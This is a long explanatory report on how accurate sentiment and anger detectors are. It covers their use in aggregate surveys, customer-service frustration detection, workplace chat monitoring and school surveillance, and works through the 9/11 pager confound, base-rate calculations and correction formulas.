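The GitHub gain is probably too large to expect elsewhere. Novielli and colleagues, who built the collection, labelled about 4,000 random comments by hand, then had software suggest labels for further comments, which people confirmed. As a result, nearly half of the collection consists of comments whose emotion a program had already recognised. *Leveraging large language models for sentiment analysis in GitHub pull request discussions* similarly reports that trained classifiers did very well on a curated collection but worse on real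 discussions. The messages chosen for labelling should therefore be a random sample of those that actually arrive.

A small number of labels may be enough for plain sentiment. Novielli and colleagues report that Senti4SD reached an F1 of 0.84 with a minimal training set and 0.87 with the full one. They also found that labels are reliable only if the readers follow clear written definitions. Using such definitions, two readers of the 4,000 GitHub comments agreed with a kappa of 0.84. The readers disagreed on 340 comments and settled all but 42 by discussion.

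A company that can't train a classifier can use the sample to correct a word list, by setting the sentiment scores of its own equivalents of "commit" and "patch" to zero. SentiStrength-SE came about in essentially this way.

Testing anger detection requires far more labelling, because a random sample of 600 messages contains only about 30 angry ones if the base rate is 5%. Searching the inbox with keywords or an existing tool finds more examples quickly, but it leaves out customers who are angry but polite, whom the tool already misses.

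## Averages over many messages compared with surveys

Many users of these tools never look at single messages. They want to know what share of this week's customers are angry, or whether a country is more anxious than it was last month. They hope that the tool's mistakes will cancel out over thousands of messages. Some do, but a mistake that did not cancel out badly distorted the results of one well-known study of anger.

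### Pager messages on 11 September 2001

In 2009 WikiLeaks published messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers around the time of the 2001 terrorist attacks. The psychologists Back, Küfner and Egloff analyzed them with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which counts words in categories such as sadness, anxiety and anger. They reported in 2010 that Americans had grown steadily angrier throughout the day of the attacks. *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), Mainz University's press release for the study, reported that anger had reached almost ten times its starting level by the end of the day and linked the finding to the confrontational politics of the Bush years.

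*Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* (Pury, 2011) reports 16,624 LIWC anger words in the same 280,074 messages. Of these, 5,974 (36%) came from almost identical messages to a single pager. They were automated requests to reboot a machine, marked "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as an angry word.

The first of these automatic requests arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 every five minutes. Total traffic fell from the afternoon onwards, so the requests made up a growing share of all messages, reaching about 17% in the last five minutes of the period. The correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message was 0.84 with the requests included and 0.20 without them.

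Some of the increase remained. Anger words per message doubled after the first attack, from 0.019 to 0.039, and then stayed roughly level. The earlier figure covers only two hours of early-morning messages, so part of the jump may be due to the time of day.

The original researchers replied within days in *Automatic or the people?* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2011). According to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, they accepted that the automatic messages had distorted the result for anger, but said that the results for sadness and anxiety were unaffected and that Pury had also found a strong increase after the first attack.

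The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* recounts that Pury came across the repeated message while looking for signs of courage. She had opened the messages in a spreadsheet, where she could read them line by line. LIWC reports only totals, so its users can easily miss a repeated message. Averaging each person's messages first, and then averaging over people, also reduces the effect of such repetition. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes this as the second generation of methods for social media data. With that method, the pager would have counted as one among thousands, however many requests it received.

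### Which errors cancel

Averaging reduces random errors because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Suppose a tool's score for a single message is typically off by 0.5 on VADER's scale from −1 to +1. The average of 10,000 such scores is typically off by 0.5 / √10,000, or 0.005. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors, which push scores in one direction. If a tool scores every message 0.05 too high, the average is also 0.05 too high, however many messages it includes.

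A constant systematic error does little harm when measuring whether mood is improving, because it shifts every week's average by the same amount. The pager study went wrong because its error grew as "CRITICAL" became more frequent during the day. Comparisons between two groups also go wrong if the tool misreads one group more often than the other.

With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are angry and a tool mislabels a random 10% of the angry messages and 10% of the calm ones. It misses 5 angry messages and flags 95 calm ones, so it labels 14% of the messages angry, when only 5% are.

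### American counties

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. The data covered 1,208 American counties from 2009 to 2015, each with at least 300 survey respondents. If errors in scoring individual tweets cancelled out in the averages, counties with happier tweets should have had more satisfied residents.

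Scores from two popular word lists correlated negatively with life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for the share of words on LIWC's positive list and −0.27 for scores from LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people have rated from sad to happy.

A few words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" accounted for about 25% of the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to +0.16, which is still weak. "Critical" was misleading here too. It is on LIWC's negative list but was more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use it more.

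The misleading positive words were most common in the South and Southeast. Collecting more tweets could not reduce this error, because it varied with region and income.

Jaidka and colleagues also tested the tools on 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions. For individuals, LIWC's positive words had a correlation of only 0.04 with well-being. Averaging by county removed most of the individual noise but left regional habits of speech, which turned the correlation negative. Models trained on labelled sentences or on people's own survey answers had correlations in the expected direction, which were below 0.25 for individuals and larger for counties.

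The most successful model was trained to predict survey results directly from each county's tweets, and its predictions correlated with those results at 0.51 to 0.64. However, an index of income and education, which uses no tweets, had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction. Words such as "mortgages" and "taxes" are more common in prosperous counties, and the trained models associate them with well-being. The model can be useful for estimating results where there is no survey, but part of what it detects is wealth.

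Surveys can also disagree with each other. In *The Geography of Happiness* (2013), tweets scored with a word list made Louisiana the saddest American state, partly because of swearing, while one survey had ranked it first for life satisfaction. That survey agreed significantly with only one of the other measures in the comparison, so it may have been the outlier.

### Weekly and daily surveys

Following one population over time avoids some of these problems, because regional habits of speech change little from week to week. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey from June 2019 to June 2021. In the survey, about 2,000 people chose which of 12 moods they had felt in the past week. Garcia and colleagues registered their predictions for the word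 lists in October 2020, before collecting the later data.

The researchers counted LIWC words in all the tweets and ran a RoBERTa classifier on 10,000 tweets a day. Men posted about 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so they gave the two genders equal weight. The table shows correlations between the weekly scores and the survey.

| Survey answer | Tool | June 2019 to October 2020 | November 2020 to June 2021 |
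|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | LIWC | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | LIWC | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | LIWC | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The results for sadness held up well in the second period, but those for fear were much weaker. Fear probably did worse because the first period included the start of the pandemic, when fear rose sharply in both the survey and the tweets. Without equal weighting of men and women, RoBERTa's correlation for fear in the second period was only 0.02.

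Garcia and colleagues point out that surveys don't match each other perfectly either. Parallel weekly polls before the 2020 American election correlated at 0.66 for support for Biden and 0.53 for Trump. That comparison may make the tweets look slightly more reliable than they are, because two polls will correlate poorly if voters' intentions hardly change.

The survey did not offer "angry" as an answer. The closest option was "frustrated", which had a correlation of 0.61 with the number of tweets that explicitly reported the feeling ("I am frustrated"). There were only about 194 such tweets a week, out of roughly 15 million. The result is encouraging for tracking anger, but it comes from searching for a fixed phrase, not from using an emotion detector.

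Averages over many messages can follow a survey even though readers and models often disagree with the writers of single posts. One explanation is that people also tweet about other people's feelings. Among tweets with anxiety words, 29% contained a word such as "she" or "them", compared with 17% of other tweets. Tweets may therefore reflect the mood of people who never post.

The closest match between message averages and survey answers comes from Austria, where Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022, *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*) collected 268,128 answers about mood from readers of the newspaper *Der Standard* over 20 days in November 2020. They compared the daily share of positive answers with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum, averaging the scores from LIWC and a German neural network. The correlation was 0.93 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.97).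 For Austrian tweets it was 0.63, and it rose to 0.90 when they compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets, an adjustment they had not planned in advance.

Those figures depend mostly on positive emotion. A good measure of negative emotion should fall when more people report a positive mood, but LIWC's negative words in the forum posts had almost no correlation with the survey (0.03). The neural network's negative score did better, at −0.57. Pellert and colleagues suspect that people often complain and swear in Austrian dialect, which LIWC's German list doesn't cover. So a company that wants to track anger should not rely on the 0.93.

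#### When the tweets cause the error

For *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024), Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues adapted a small language model to each week's tweets from 21,576 British users, then gave it YouGov's question about mood. Over 35 weeks, from November 2019 to June 2020, the model's answers followed the survey well for "scared", "sad", "happy" and "frustrated", but moved in the opposite direction for "optimistic".

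An ordinary classifier that labelled the same tweets one by one also showed optimism moving in the opposite direction from the survey. Both methods showed a second rise in fear around 1 June 2020, when Britain was lifting some lockdown rules, but the survey did not. Such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance, so the cause is more likely in the tweets themselves, and a more accurate classifier would not fix it. Worried people may post more, or people may express optimism differently online.

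Surveys have their own random error, especially for small areas. *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) reports that a large Gallup panel from 2020 averaged 8.75 answers per county per week, compared with the 50 needed for reliable figures. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2023) found that tweets and surveys agreed more closely over larger areas and longer periods. At the national level, the correlation was 0.68 between anxiety in tweets and worry in the survey, and 0.39 between depression in tweets and sadness in the survey.

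### Correcting the share of angry messages

A high correlation doesn't mean that the level is right. If a tool's recall and false positive rate stay the same, the share of messages it flags depends on the true share like this:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The flagged share then rises and falls linearly with the true rate, even when the two are far apart. Take a tool with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 25%, about the rate SpanEmo had on Los Angeles tweets with few AAVE features. If 5% of messages are angry, the tool flags 0.80 × 5% + 0.25 × 95% = 27.75% of them. If anger doubles to 10%, the tool flags 30.5%, and a manager could easily mistake the change for noise.

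Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (27.75% − 25%) / (80% − 25%) = 5%, the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical tests and applies it to language models that grade text. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) gives the same formula for sentiment classifiers.

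Moreo and Sebastiani (2020), in *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, tested the correction on 11 collections of tweets. From each collection they drew 5,775 samples of 100 tweets, with every mix of positive, neutral and negative. Counting a classifier's labels gave shares that were wrong by 11 percentage points on average. A three-category version of the correction reduced the error to 8 points, and a version that used the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels reduced it to 6.5. Even with the correction, a manager could miss a change of 5 points.

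#### Groups with different error rates

The correction works only if the error rates are right for the messages being measured. Suppose the company also receives messages from a second group, for whom the tool's false positive rate is actually 60%, as SpanEmo's was on AAVE-dense tweets, while recall is still 80% and the true rate of anger is still 5%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
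| True rate of anger | 5% | 5% |
| Real false positive rate | 25% | 60% |
| Flagged share | 27.75% | 61% |
| Corrected with a false positive rate of 25% | 5% | 65% |
| Corrected with the group's own rate | 5% | 5% |

The wrong correction widens the false gap between the two equally angry groups from 33 points to 60. The correction divides by recall minus the false positive rate, here 0.55, which enlarges any mistake in the assumed rates. Even if the false positive rate were 30% instead of the assumed 25%, a true 5% would be estimated as nearly 14%.

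Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when a language model graded two other models' answers to test questions. The grader told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. In one subject, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for everything being compared before using one set for all of it.

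Another method avoids assumptions about how the tool makes mistakes. The company has people label a random sample of each group's messages, finds how much larger the share flagged by the tool is than the share people call angry, and subtracts that difference from the tool's figure for the whole group. If the tool flags 61% of the second group's sample and people call 5% angry, the company subtracts 56 points. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that methods of this kind need new labels for every application. Rogan and Gladen's formula can reuse old labels when anger becomes more common, provided that the error rates haven't changed.

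#### How many labels it takes

Labelling 300 random messages and counting the angry ones would give an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 points. Using the same 300 labels to estimate the first group's error rates, then applying the formula to a million messages, would give an uncertainty of about 9 points. Subtracting the difference instead would give an uncertainty of about 5 points. A tool this inaccurate makes the estimate less precise than the hand count alone, however many messages it processes. Even with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the formula's uncertainty would be about 2 points, only slightly better than counting by hand.

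A company that wants a single figure for the share of angry messages therefore does not need a tool. A tool is more useful for weekly figures, because the company can reuse one large set of labels in the formula until the messages change enough to alter the tool's error rates.

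## Observations of systems in use

Companies seldom publish how well their emotion detectors work on their own customers. Telepathy Labs, a Zurich company whose software books appointments and routes enquiries, is an exception. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) uses 555 dialogues from a week of the live service, 270 about arranging an appointment and 285 about finding the right person or department. Users averaged 3.1 words and punctuation marks per turn and 7.8 per dialogue. The paper mentions recordings and hang-ups, so these were probably phone calls converted to text, which loses the tone of voice.

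Three of the company's experts marked each dialogue as frustrated or not. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, and the team settled the disagreements afterwards. Nobody asked the callers how they had felt, so the labels reflect only the experts' judgment.

### Frustration without angry words

The company's own detector searched each turn for swear words, insults and words for negative emotions, and marked the dialogue as frustrated if it found any. It had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01. Going by the published scores, about 183 of the 555 dialogues were frustrated and the detector flagged one of them, so its precision is based on a single dialogue. Its macro-F1 was 0.41, while a program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.40.

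The table compares it with other methods. Precision and recall are for frustrated dialogues.

| Method | Text supplied | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed word list | Each user turn | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier (RoBERTa) | Last user turn | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier (RoBERTa) | Whole dialogue | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Classifier using repetition and length | Whole dialogue | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
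| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole dialogue | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole dialogue | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole dialogue | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Callers mostly showed frustration by repeating a request. In one of the paper's examples, a caller can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system offers the next free slot anyway. If a caller answers "after six, please" for the third time, that turn contains no negative word and looks the same as a first request. The language models therefore did much worse when they received only the last turn. With only that turn and no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.67 and Llama 0.63. With two examples, both scored 0.75.

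The sentiment classifier performed worse on whole dialogues because they included the system's own lines. It counted the system's "I'm sorry" as negative sentiment and flagged about nine in ten of the calm dialogues.

The classifier in the fourth row uses ten measurements, such as how similar each user turn is to the one before and how long the dialogue has lasted, none of which concern emotion. It beat every sentiment and emotion classifier in the study, though it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to this kind of dialogue and used the others as supplied. Even so, someone running a booking line might do better to count repeated requests than to buy an emotion detector.

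Some of the language models' success comes from the instruction, which listed repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long unresolved conversations as signs of frustration. That definition is sensible for this service, but a company with a different definition would have to write its own instruction and repeat the test.

The same instruction may have contributed to one of the remaining errors, although it included a warning that some back and forth is normal in bookings. Callers choosing a time often say "no" several times in a row because they are busy on those days, and all the methods tended to mistake this for frustration. The language models also did poorly on dialogues of up to three turns, which contain little information. Callers averaged 7.8 words in total and 3.1 words a turn, so dialogues that short must have been common.

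The two GPT-4o rows show how much the choice of instruction matters. Without examples, the model found about 176 of the 183 frustrated callers but also flagged about 63 of the 372 calm ones. With two examples, it found only about 121 frustrated callers but flagged about 11 calm ones. If a flag just transfers the caller to a member of staff, the version without examples is probably better, provided there are enough staff.

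Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also compared their data with EmoWOZ, a public collection of mostly role-played customer dialogues. Real users repeated themselves in 8% of turns, compared with 2.1% in EmoWOZ, and often asked for a human, which the role-players almost never did. Volunteers with nothing at stake can accept a mistake and move on. A tool that does well on role-played complaints may therefore miss the repetition in real ones.

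### Swearing at a coding assistant

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, used a fixed search pattern to flag profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The pattern was in the roughly 512,000 lines of the program's source code that Anthropic accidentally exposed on 31 March 2026. In Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*, a developer who examined the code says that a match is recorded as "is_negative: true" and doesn't change the assistant's behaviour. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the company puts the signal on a dashboard to help judge whether people are having a good experience.

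The independent developer Alex Kim, who wrote about the pattern in *The Claude Code Source Leak* on the day of the leak, gave Scientific American the same interpretation. Kim called it a product health metric that shows whether frustration is rising or falling between releases. A pattern search also costs practically nothing, whereas running a language model on every message would be expensive at that scale.

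A list that misses nearly all frustrated messages can still measure trends, as long as it misses the same share each time. Suppose that 10% of a million messages are frustrated, and that the list matches 1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 1,900 messages. If frustration rises to 12% after a new release, it flags 2,080. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the count rises by only 9% while frustration rises by 20%, so the count shows the direction of the change better than its size.

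A count of angry messages can change because the users have changed. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used an automatic content filter to find harassing messages in 777,453 English conversations with 25 chatbots from 2023. In users' first messages, sent before the chatbot had replied, the share of harassment ranged from 0.2% for one chatbot to 7% for another. In messages that followed a reply, the range was only 0.3% to 2.3%. Most of the difference between chatbots therefore came from who was using them. If a new release of a coding assistant attracts people who swear more, its count of angry messages will rise even if the product has improved. Comparing the same users before and after the release would avoid most of this error.

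Zeng and colleagues also checked what a list of patterns finds by having a language model judge samples of the matches. One of the researchers relabelled some of those matches and mostly agreed with the model.

| Type of match | Matches judged | Aimed at the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 78 | 11.5% |
| Insults | 70 | 30% |
| Threats | 73 | 49% |

The judge rejected fiction, role-play, quotations and text that the user wanted translated or classified. With a sample of this size, the true figure for profanity could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. The measured figure probably understates how useful the list would be in a coding tool, because programmers rarely ask for erotic fiction, as many of these users did, and because someone who swears at a bug may well be frustrated but would not count as hostile to the chatbot. None of the accounts of the leak gives an error rate for Claude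 Code's own pattern.

Programmers push back on coding assistants far more often than they swear. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding assistants, about 69% of them with Claude Code. A language model, given each message and the conversation before it, classified 45.7% of users' turns as corrections, rejections or reports of failure. Pushback is a much broader signal than swearing, but it doesn't measure frustration either. A model also rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so much of the pushback must be ordinary work, in which someone asks for a change and gets it.

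Language models also report complaints that users did not make. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which the assistant had gone wrong and the developer had objected. The model searched whole sessions because an objection may make sense only beside an instruction from several turns earlier. It returned 29,896 episodes, but kept only 16,118 after a second pass in which it checked each one against the quoted evidence. In one recurring mistake, the model flagged behaviour it considered wrong although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Two experts accepted 93% of a sample of 200 episodes that remained after the second pass. The search could not detect dissatisfaction among developers who discarded the assistant's work without comment.

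A company that only wants a trend doesn't need to check every message. For each release, it could run a language model on a random sample of conversations, which would cost far less than checking all of them and would find frustration expressed without swearing. The drawback is privacy, since the model has to process whole conversations, while a pattern that matches swear words only requires storing a yes or no.

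Even a yes-or-no flag for swearing can cause problems if the company starts using it for another purpose. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users' knowledge or consent. A swearing flag would be a poor basis for deciding which customers get help, because most frustrated people never trigger it and some who do are not frustrated. The leaked code did contain one fairly harmless use in individual cases. According to the developer whom Tangermann quotes, when an Anthropic employee seemed frustrated, the program offered to share the transcript as a bug report, which an employee flagged by mistake could decline.

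### Workplace chat

Employers buy sentiment tools that track the tone of a team's Slack messages and e-mails over time and usually report it to managers or the personnel department. In Green (2026), *Employee listening*, Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner says that such a tool can show that tone has worsened but not whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Burton advises employers to ask staff directly as well.

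The fall in the score may not reflect a change in mood. If a team spends a week repairing a broken server, its messages will contain more words like "failure" and "critical", as the pager messages of 2001 did. Random error is a smaller concern, since it mostly averages out over a few hundred messages. So a clear drop probably reflects a real change in the messages, and the manager has to find out whether the subject or the mood changed.

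Anna Tavis of New York University, whom Green also interviewed, calls surveys very inaccurate and expects data from communication systems to replace much of what they do. Tavis may be right, but the comparison also needs an error rate for the chat tools, and Green reports none. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, defends surveys because they ask people to interpret their own experience. Erickson's argument fits the evidence on writer labels better, although staff who distrust their employer may not answer a survey honestly.

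The second kind of tool flags individuals. The vendors in Dunham (2026), *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, include Smarsh and Global Relay, whose language models scan e-mails, chats and meeting transcripts for misconduct. Unlike a list of forbidden words, these tools can weigh tone and recurring patterns across thousands of conversations. Christopher To of Rutgers University sees this as an advantage because a manager who is pleasant in public may write very differently to one subordinate.

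But To also points out that the software covers only part of a relationship. It has no record of what people say in person, and a harsh message may be a joke between friends or a manager setting a legitimate limit. To recommends using the output to decide which cases a person should examine first, and asking vendors for their rates of false alarms and missed cases, preferably verified by an outside party and broken down by protected group. Dunham's article gives no such rates for any product. Without them, an employer can't tell whether a manager with three flags is a bully or just blunt, or whether the tool flags some employees more often because of their dialect.

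### Students' messages

American schools use monitoring software on a much larger scale. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, identified 14 companies that sell it and examined their websites. The software scans what students write or look up, and when it finds something worrying, it sends the text and the student's name to school staff. It looks for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying rather than emotions, but it depends on the same kind of judgement about short informal messages.

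Ten of the companies said they used artificial intelligence to flag text, but only six said people reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and seven covered social media. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police. O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether these services work.

The companies keep their false alarm rates private, according to Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press report. The best public count comes from records the Associated Press requested from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The other two rows of the table come from public board meetings in Polk County and from an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). All three districts used a product called Gaggle.

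| District | Period | Alerts | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | over 1,200 incidents | Officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | nearly 2,200 students | No count of false alarms |

In Lawrence, the people who handled the alerts judged a little over a third of them worth raising. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms, or about one in six of all alerts. One student said that the software had flagged the editing of a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. School officials say that the software also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody has counted the students in trouble whom it missed,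 so its recall is unknown.

About one in seven Polk County alerts led to an involuntary hospitalisation case, but this doesn't confirm that those alerts were right, because such a case is meant to find out whether someone is in danger. Polk County also recorded only about 125 alerts a year among more than 100,000 students, while one in ten students in Vancouver had an alert in a single year. Polk County's safety office probably received only the most serious alerts. The districts may also have used different settings. Either explanation means that Lawrence's false alarm rate can't simply be applied elsewhere.

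At Vancouver's School of Arts and Academics, one in four students had an alert. The principal's office called in one student over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students presumably write a lot of fiction, which was also a common source of false matches in the chatbot conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied.

#### What happens after an alert

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on who receives it. A counsellor in Vancouver told reporters that even a less serious alert is a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. But alerts can also leave some students worse off. Newsday reports that, in the records Vancouver released, at least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about their gender identity.

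Lurye describes a far worse outcome in Tennessee in August 2023. Friends had been teasing a 13-year-old girl about her tan by calling her Mexican, which she isn't. When asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat on a school account. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

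A more accurate classifier would not necessarily have helped, because the message looks like a threat on its own. Only the earlier teasing shows that it was a bad joke, which a person could have checked in minutes. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said that the product is intended to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way.

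Automated detection by social media companies can also lead to arrests without a school's involvement. In a Florida case that Lurye reports, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

Outsiders have little information to judge the products by. Gaggle has claimed to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with a ManagedMethods product. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports that students asked for records about the change in October 2025 and that the district produced none. In 2026 the judge ordered it to comply. Without such records, nobody outside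 the district can repeat the Associated Press's count for the new software.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that checks its alerts with the student. When the software detects a possible mention of self-harm, violence or abuse in a student's message, the chatbot says it is concerned about a risk of serious harm and asks whether this is right. If the student confirms a severe problem, the program asks further questions, directs the student to a hotline and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a member of the clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to make sure it was a false alarm.

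Asking the question gets the student's own answer before staff receive an alert, which no other system here does. A girl who had made a joke could have said so. A frightened student may also say no, so the method still depends on the clinician who reads the chat afterwards. The method also works only if the student is already talking to the chatbot, and a question like this would be much stranger in a private conversation between friends.

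## From scores to decisions: false alarms, thresholds and law

A counsellor who receives an alert about a student, or a manager who sees a flag beside an employee's name, mainly wants to know how likely the warning is to be right. That depends heavily on how common anger is among the messages the tool checks, so it can't be worked out from the tool's accuracy or recall alone.

### How many flags are right

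Suppose a tool checks N messages and b is the base rate of anger. Then N × b messages are angry, and the tool flags a share r of them (its recall). The other N × (1 − b) are calm, and the tool flags a share f of those (its false positive rate). N cancels out, which leaves:

share of flags that are right = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This share is the tool's precision. If recall is 80%, 5% of messages are angry and the false positive rate is 25%, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.2375), or about 14%. With a false positive rate of 60%, it is under 7%. SpanEmo's false positive rate was roughly 25% on Los Angeles tweets with few AAVE features and 60% on those with many. If two groups of customers were equally angry and the tool had these false positive rates on their messages, about one flag in seven would be right for the first group and one in fifteen for the second.

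The table gives the share of flags that are right for a tool with a recall of 80%.

| Share of messages that are angry | False positive rate 2% | 5% | 25% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 68% | 46% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 91% | 80% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% | 76% | 57% |

A vendor that tests its product on a set of messages, half of them angry, can truthfully report that 76% of its flags are right. With the same error rates, only 14% of the product's flags would be right in an inbox where one message in twenty is angry. For half the flags in that inbox to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 4%. Among the tools that Dorn and colleagues found accurate enough to compare, the lowest false positive rate was about 7%, and only on tweets with few AAVE features.

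False alarms are a much bigger problem when the event is rare. If one student message in 10,000 is a real threat, a tool that caught every threat and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other messages would be correct in roughly one flag out of 100. It could still be useful, since a person would have about 100 messages to read instead of 10,000. The harm comes when a school or the police treat each flag as a confirmed threat.

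### Many checks on the same person

Monitoring software checks the same people repeatedly, and an employee can easily write 20 messages in a morning. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of calm messages and its errors are independent, the chance that none of 20 calm messages is flagged is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. So 64% of people who write 20 calm messages would be flagged at least once.

A count of flags is useful only when divided by the number of messages the person wrote. Requiring three flags before acting works fairly well after 20 messages, when only 8% of calm people would have three or more, but after 200 messages more than 99% of them would.

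Errors are rarely independent, though. A person who swears cheerfully, writes in a dialect the tool misreads or works on a product full of words like "kill" and "crash" will trigger the same mistake repeatedly. If the tool wrongly flags 41% of the calm messages of one person in ten and only 1% of everyone else's, the average false alarm rate is still 5%.

| Calm people with this many flags after 20 messages | Same 5% rate for everyone | The misread tenth (41%) | Everyone else (1%) | All people, uneven rates |
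|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | nearly 100% | 18% | 26% |
| Three or more | 8% | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 10% |

When errors cluster like this, fewer people receive a flag overall, which looks like an improvement. But the three-flag rule, which was meant to filter out chance errors, picks out almost exactly the people the tool misreads. A long series of flags is hardly better evidence than one flag if a single habit of speech caused them all, though a manager will find it more convincing. The series becomes stronger evidence only if the flagged messages have little in common.

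### When a flag is worth acting on

Whether a one-in-seven chance of being right is good enough depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that a message is angry. Acting on it costs something if the writer was calm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing costs something if the writer was angry, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, and rearranging gives the rule:

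act when p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a help desk can pass customers from a chatbot to an experienced member of staff. Doing this unnecessarily wastes $3 of staff time, and leaving an angry customer with the chatbot loses $30 of business on average. Passing a customer on is then worthwhile if the probability that they are angry is above 3 / 33, or about 9%. A tool whose flags are right only 14% of the time is therefore worth using, and since only about 1.4% of the messages it doesn't flag are angry, those customers are better left with the chatbot. But if the tool's false positive rate is 60% for some group of customers, less than 7% of its flags for that group are right, and acting on them costs more than it saves.

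The rule also helps choose between two versions of a tool. On the Telepathy Labs dialogues, GPT-4o prompted without examples missed about 55 fewer frustrated callers than GPT-4o prompted with two, but wrongly flagged about 52 more calm ones. The version without examples is therefore the better choice unless transferring a calm caller is worse than failing to transfer a frustrated one.

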